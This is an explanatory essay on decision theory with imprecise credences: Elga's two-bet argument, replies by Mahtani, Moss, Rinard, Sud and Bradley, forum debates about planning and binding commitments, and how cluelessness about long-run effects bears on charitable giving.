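Elga mentions, in conceding the point, that the worst-case rule has its own disadvantage because it can make an agent pay to avoid free information, as with White's painted coin. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) shows that Good's theorem about free evidence does not hold for imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision rules that people have proposed.

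The AI researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel tried to keep the worst-case rule and remove this problem by developing *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning agents whose hypotheses are sets of probability functions. One hypothesis might be that every second digit in a sequence is 0, with no claim about the other digits. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value. When it receives evidence, it keeps track of what its policy would have earned if the evidence had been different. With White's coin, an agent that planned to buy the ticket whichever face appeared would still buy it after looking, because it would count the results for both faces together.

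Mahtani raises a different objection, which applies to any defence that relies on an agent predicting her own choices. Suppose you are offered a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains in London at midday on a date several years away. You would gladly pay 1 cent and would refuse to pay 99 cents, but at 45 cents you might waver and decide on a whim. Mahtani compares this to guessing whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets, where a correct guess wins the jar. You would give an answer, but you could easily have given the other one.

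In another of Mahtani's examples, a bookmaker offers you such tickets at 50 and 51 cents and you buy both. The tickets then blow away. Five minutes later he makes the same offer and you refuse both, although you have learned nothing more about the weather. Mahtani considers such instability typical of people with imprecise credences. If so, you cannot predict what you will do about bet B. A worst-case agent whose range starts at 0.1 would be predictable, because she would never pay more than 10 cents. Mahtani asks why we should then say that she lacks a precise credence.

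One answer is that her buying and selling prices would still differ, at 10 and 80 cents if her range is 0.1 to 0.8. Her behaviour would be stable, but someone who maximises expected value with a single credence would buy and sell at the same price. Mahtani's description fits many ordinary people, whereas Elga's argument concerns perfectly rational agents, who might be more predictable. The objection does show that the worst-case rule explains poorly how people with vague opinions normally avoid refusing both bets. Mahtani thinks the planning and sequence proposals could explain this, if their defenders can answer Elga's objections.

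### Acting on one member of the set

Moss proposes that an agent with a credal set should *identify with* one of its functions and act on it, much as someone facing a moral dilemma might commit to one side. If the agent identifies with a function that gives rain a probability of 0.7, she refuses bet A and accepts bet B. She may later identify with a different function, but would rarely do so between two bets offered in quick succession. As long as she keeps the same function, she cannot refuse both bets.

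This raises the question of whether her credence is really imprecise. Lennertz (2022) points out that if a person always had to act on one particular function, it would be hard to say why that function wasn't her precise credal state. Moss avoids this problem because the agent's credal set doesn't determine which function the agent identifies with. Lennertz finds the comparison with moral dilemmas suggestive but wants a fuller explanation. He looks for one in acceptance, the attitude he also uses to explain Amy's decision about her package. On this approach, you can rely on a precise credence to make a decision without having that credence.

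Two other philosophers reach similar results. Susanna Rinard argues that if the functions disagree about A, it is indeterminate whether refusing A is permissible, and likewise for B. But refusing both is definitely wrong, because it is not the best choice under any of the functions. Under Rohan Sud's rule, an agent must avoid any action that could become part of a bad sequence when an alternative could not. If she refuses A, she could then refuse B as well, so she must accept A.

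Seamus Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, objects that all three theories go wrong when an agent faces Ellsberg's choices one after the other. Suppose you choose between bets 1 and 2 on one draw from the urn, then between bets 3 and 4 on a second draw. The first ball goes back before the second draw, and you make both choices before you see either result. Each bet pays 1 dollar if it wins. If *b* is the probability of black, the expected totals are:

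| Bets chosen | Expected total (dollars) |
|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 4/3 − b |
| 2 and 4 | 2/3 + b |
| 2 and 3 | 1 |

Bets 1 and 3 do better than bets 1 and 4 if *b* is below 1/3, and bets 2 and 4 do better if it is above 1/3. Bets 1 and 4 are among the best only if *b* is exactly 1/3. The agent is then indifferent, so a tiny increase in the prize for black would make her switch. Unlike the worst-case rule, the three theories therefore cannot justify a firm preference for the known chances.

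To stop an agent from refusing both of Elga's bets, the theories require her choices to make sense under a single probability function. Bradley notes that this requirement also rules out Ellsberg's pattern, which no single function supports. A defender could reply that preferring the known chances is a mistake, but Bradley points out that many people adopted credal sets partly to justify that preference, and that arguments against it are often arguments against imprecise credences too. The reply is easier to accept for someone who uses credal sets mainly because the evidence is unspecific.

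### Does planning ahead answer Elga?

In July 2026, Vasco Grilo posted a summary of Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, and readers debated whether planning ahead solves the problem. One commenter, Evan, argued that an agent who knows about both bets is choosing among four options, not making two separate decisions. Accepting both is certain to do better than accepting neither, so she can rule out "neither" without considering the probability of rain. That is correct when she makes the plan, but it doesn't explain why she must accept B later, after she has refused A and can decide again.

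In the discussion of Elga's argument, Michael St Jules offered a way to decide whether to accept the first bet, A, without relying on a plan. He observed that accepting A rules out ending up with neither bet. Suppose you aren't sure what you will do about B. If you would accept B after accepting A but refuse it after refusing A, accepting A leaves you 5 dollars better off for certain. For every other combination of later choices, neither accepting nor refusing A is certain to do better. St Jules recommends ignoring those combinations and accepting A.

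Grilo replied that imprecise credences were supposed to leave A optional. St Jules answered that they do if A is offered alone, but needn't if the agent knows that B will follow. This answer is fair, but his instruction to ignore undecided cases is weaker. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the agent's later choices would combine in the helpful way, that chance would settle the decision about A, and the cases the agent couldn't compare would have no effect.

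*Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, proposes a binding commitment instead of a plan. If the agent binds herself to accept B if she refuses A, she has no second choice to make. Elga's comparison with Sally then doesn't apply, because it concerns two situations in which B can still be refused. DiGiovanni concludes that the argument supports committing oneself to avoiding sure losses, not adopting precise credences. He adds that someone who thinks her evidence supports an imprecise credence would have to override her own judgement to adopt a precise one.

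An agent who can bind herself escapes Elga's argument, but not everyone can. Without a binding commitment, she needs a reason to carry out her plan. This is easier for her than in most puzzles about keeping resolutions, where a person has to act against her current preference. Once she has refused A, she prefers neither accepting nor refusing B, given her credal set, so she can follow the plan without doing anything she thinks is worse. Elga can still say that she is only permitted to keep the plan, not required to. But the plan is a simple policy that always avoids the bad result, and she can adopt it without pretending to know how likely rain is.

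### Choices with very long-run effects

Grilo became interested in Elga because of a practical dispute over whether people who want to do the most good have any grounds for preferring one action to another. The argument that they have none fails if rational credences must be precise. DiGiovanni defends a version of that argument, and he denies that two bets on the weather can show that people should follow their best guess about which projects to support.

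The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of *cluelessness* about the distant effects of our actions. In simple cases, the unknown effects are symmetrical. Helping someone across the road might change which people are born centuries from now, but we have no more reason to expect this to be good than bad, so we can reasonably ignore it. In complex cases, we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria may change the size of a population, which could affect living standards and the environment in many ways.

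Suppose a donation does 10 units of good now and has a long-run effect that is either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm. If *p* is the probability that the long-run effect is good, the donation's expected value is:

10 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 990

With a precise credence of 0.5, the expected value is 10 units, so the donor should give. If her credence ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, the expected value ranges from −90 to 110 units, so giving is better than doing nothing on some of the probability functions and worse on others. The short-run benefit would have to exceed 100 units for giving to be better on all of them.

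Andreas Mogensen combines this kind of uncertainty with maximality. He argues that someone who cares about the whole future may be unable to say that donating to a charity that prevents malaria is better than donating to one that grants wishes to sick children. Maximality would then permit either donation. DiGiovanni's example of a pause in AI development has the same structure. If the possible good and harm are equally large and the credence that a pause would help ranges from 0.45 to 0.65, neither pausing nor continuing has the higher expected value under every probability function in the set.

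Critics object that this permits far too much. Most people think preventing malaria is clearly the better use of the money, and a rule that doesn't support that judgement seems to offer no guidance exactly when the stakes are highest. A defender can reply that this is not evidence of a fault in the rule, because if a rule always recommended something, its recommendation would be arbitrary whenever the evidence favoured no option. The worst-case rule would not satisfy the critics either, because if doing nothing counts as 0, it forbids the donation on account of the possible −90.

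A more specific complaint is that maximality gives every function in the set a veto, however implausible it is. One remedy is to remove the least plausible functions. But the donor's lowest credence would have to rise from 0.45 to above 0.495 before every remaining function favoured giving. To remove that many, she needs to be almost certain that the long-run effects are not slightly more likely to be bad than good, and her uncertainty about that is what made her clueless. She would also need another arbitrary cut-off. But if she keeps every function, her decision may depend on one that she finds barely credible.

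A credal set can still guide a choice when options offset each other's risks. In the July exchange about Elga's paper, Evan described a donor who worries that climate policy may hold back economic growth and that growth may harm the climate. If the direct benefit of each outweighs the side effects of the other, some combination of the two could be better than doing nothing under every probability function in the set, even if neither is on its own. Elga's bets work the same way, since each may lose 10 dollars but together they always gain 5. This helps only if the donor knows how the risks offset each other, and she usually won't know this when the effects are centuries away.
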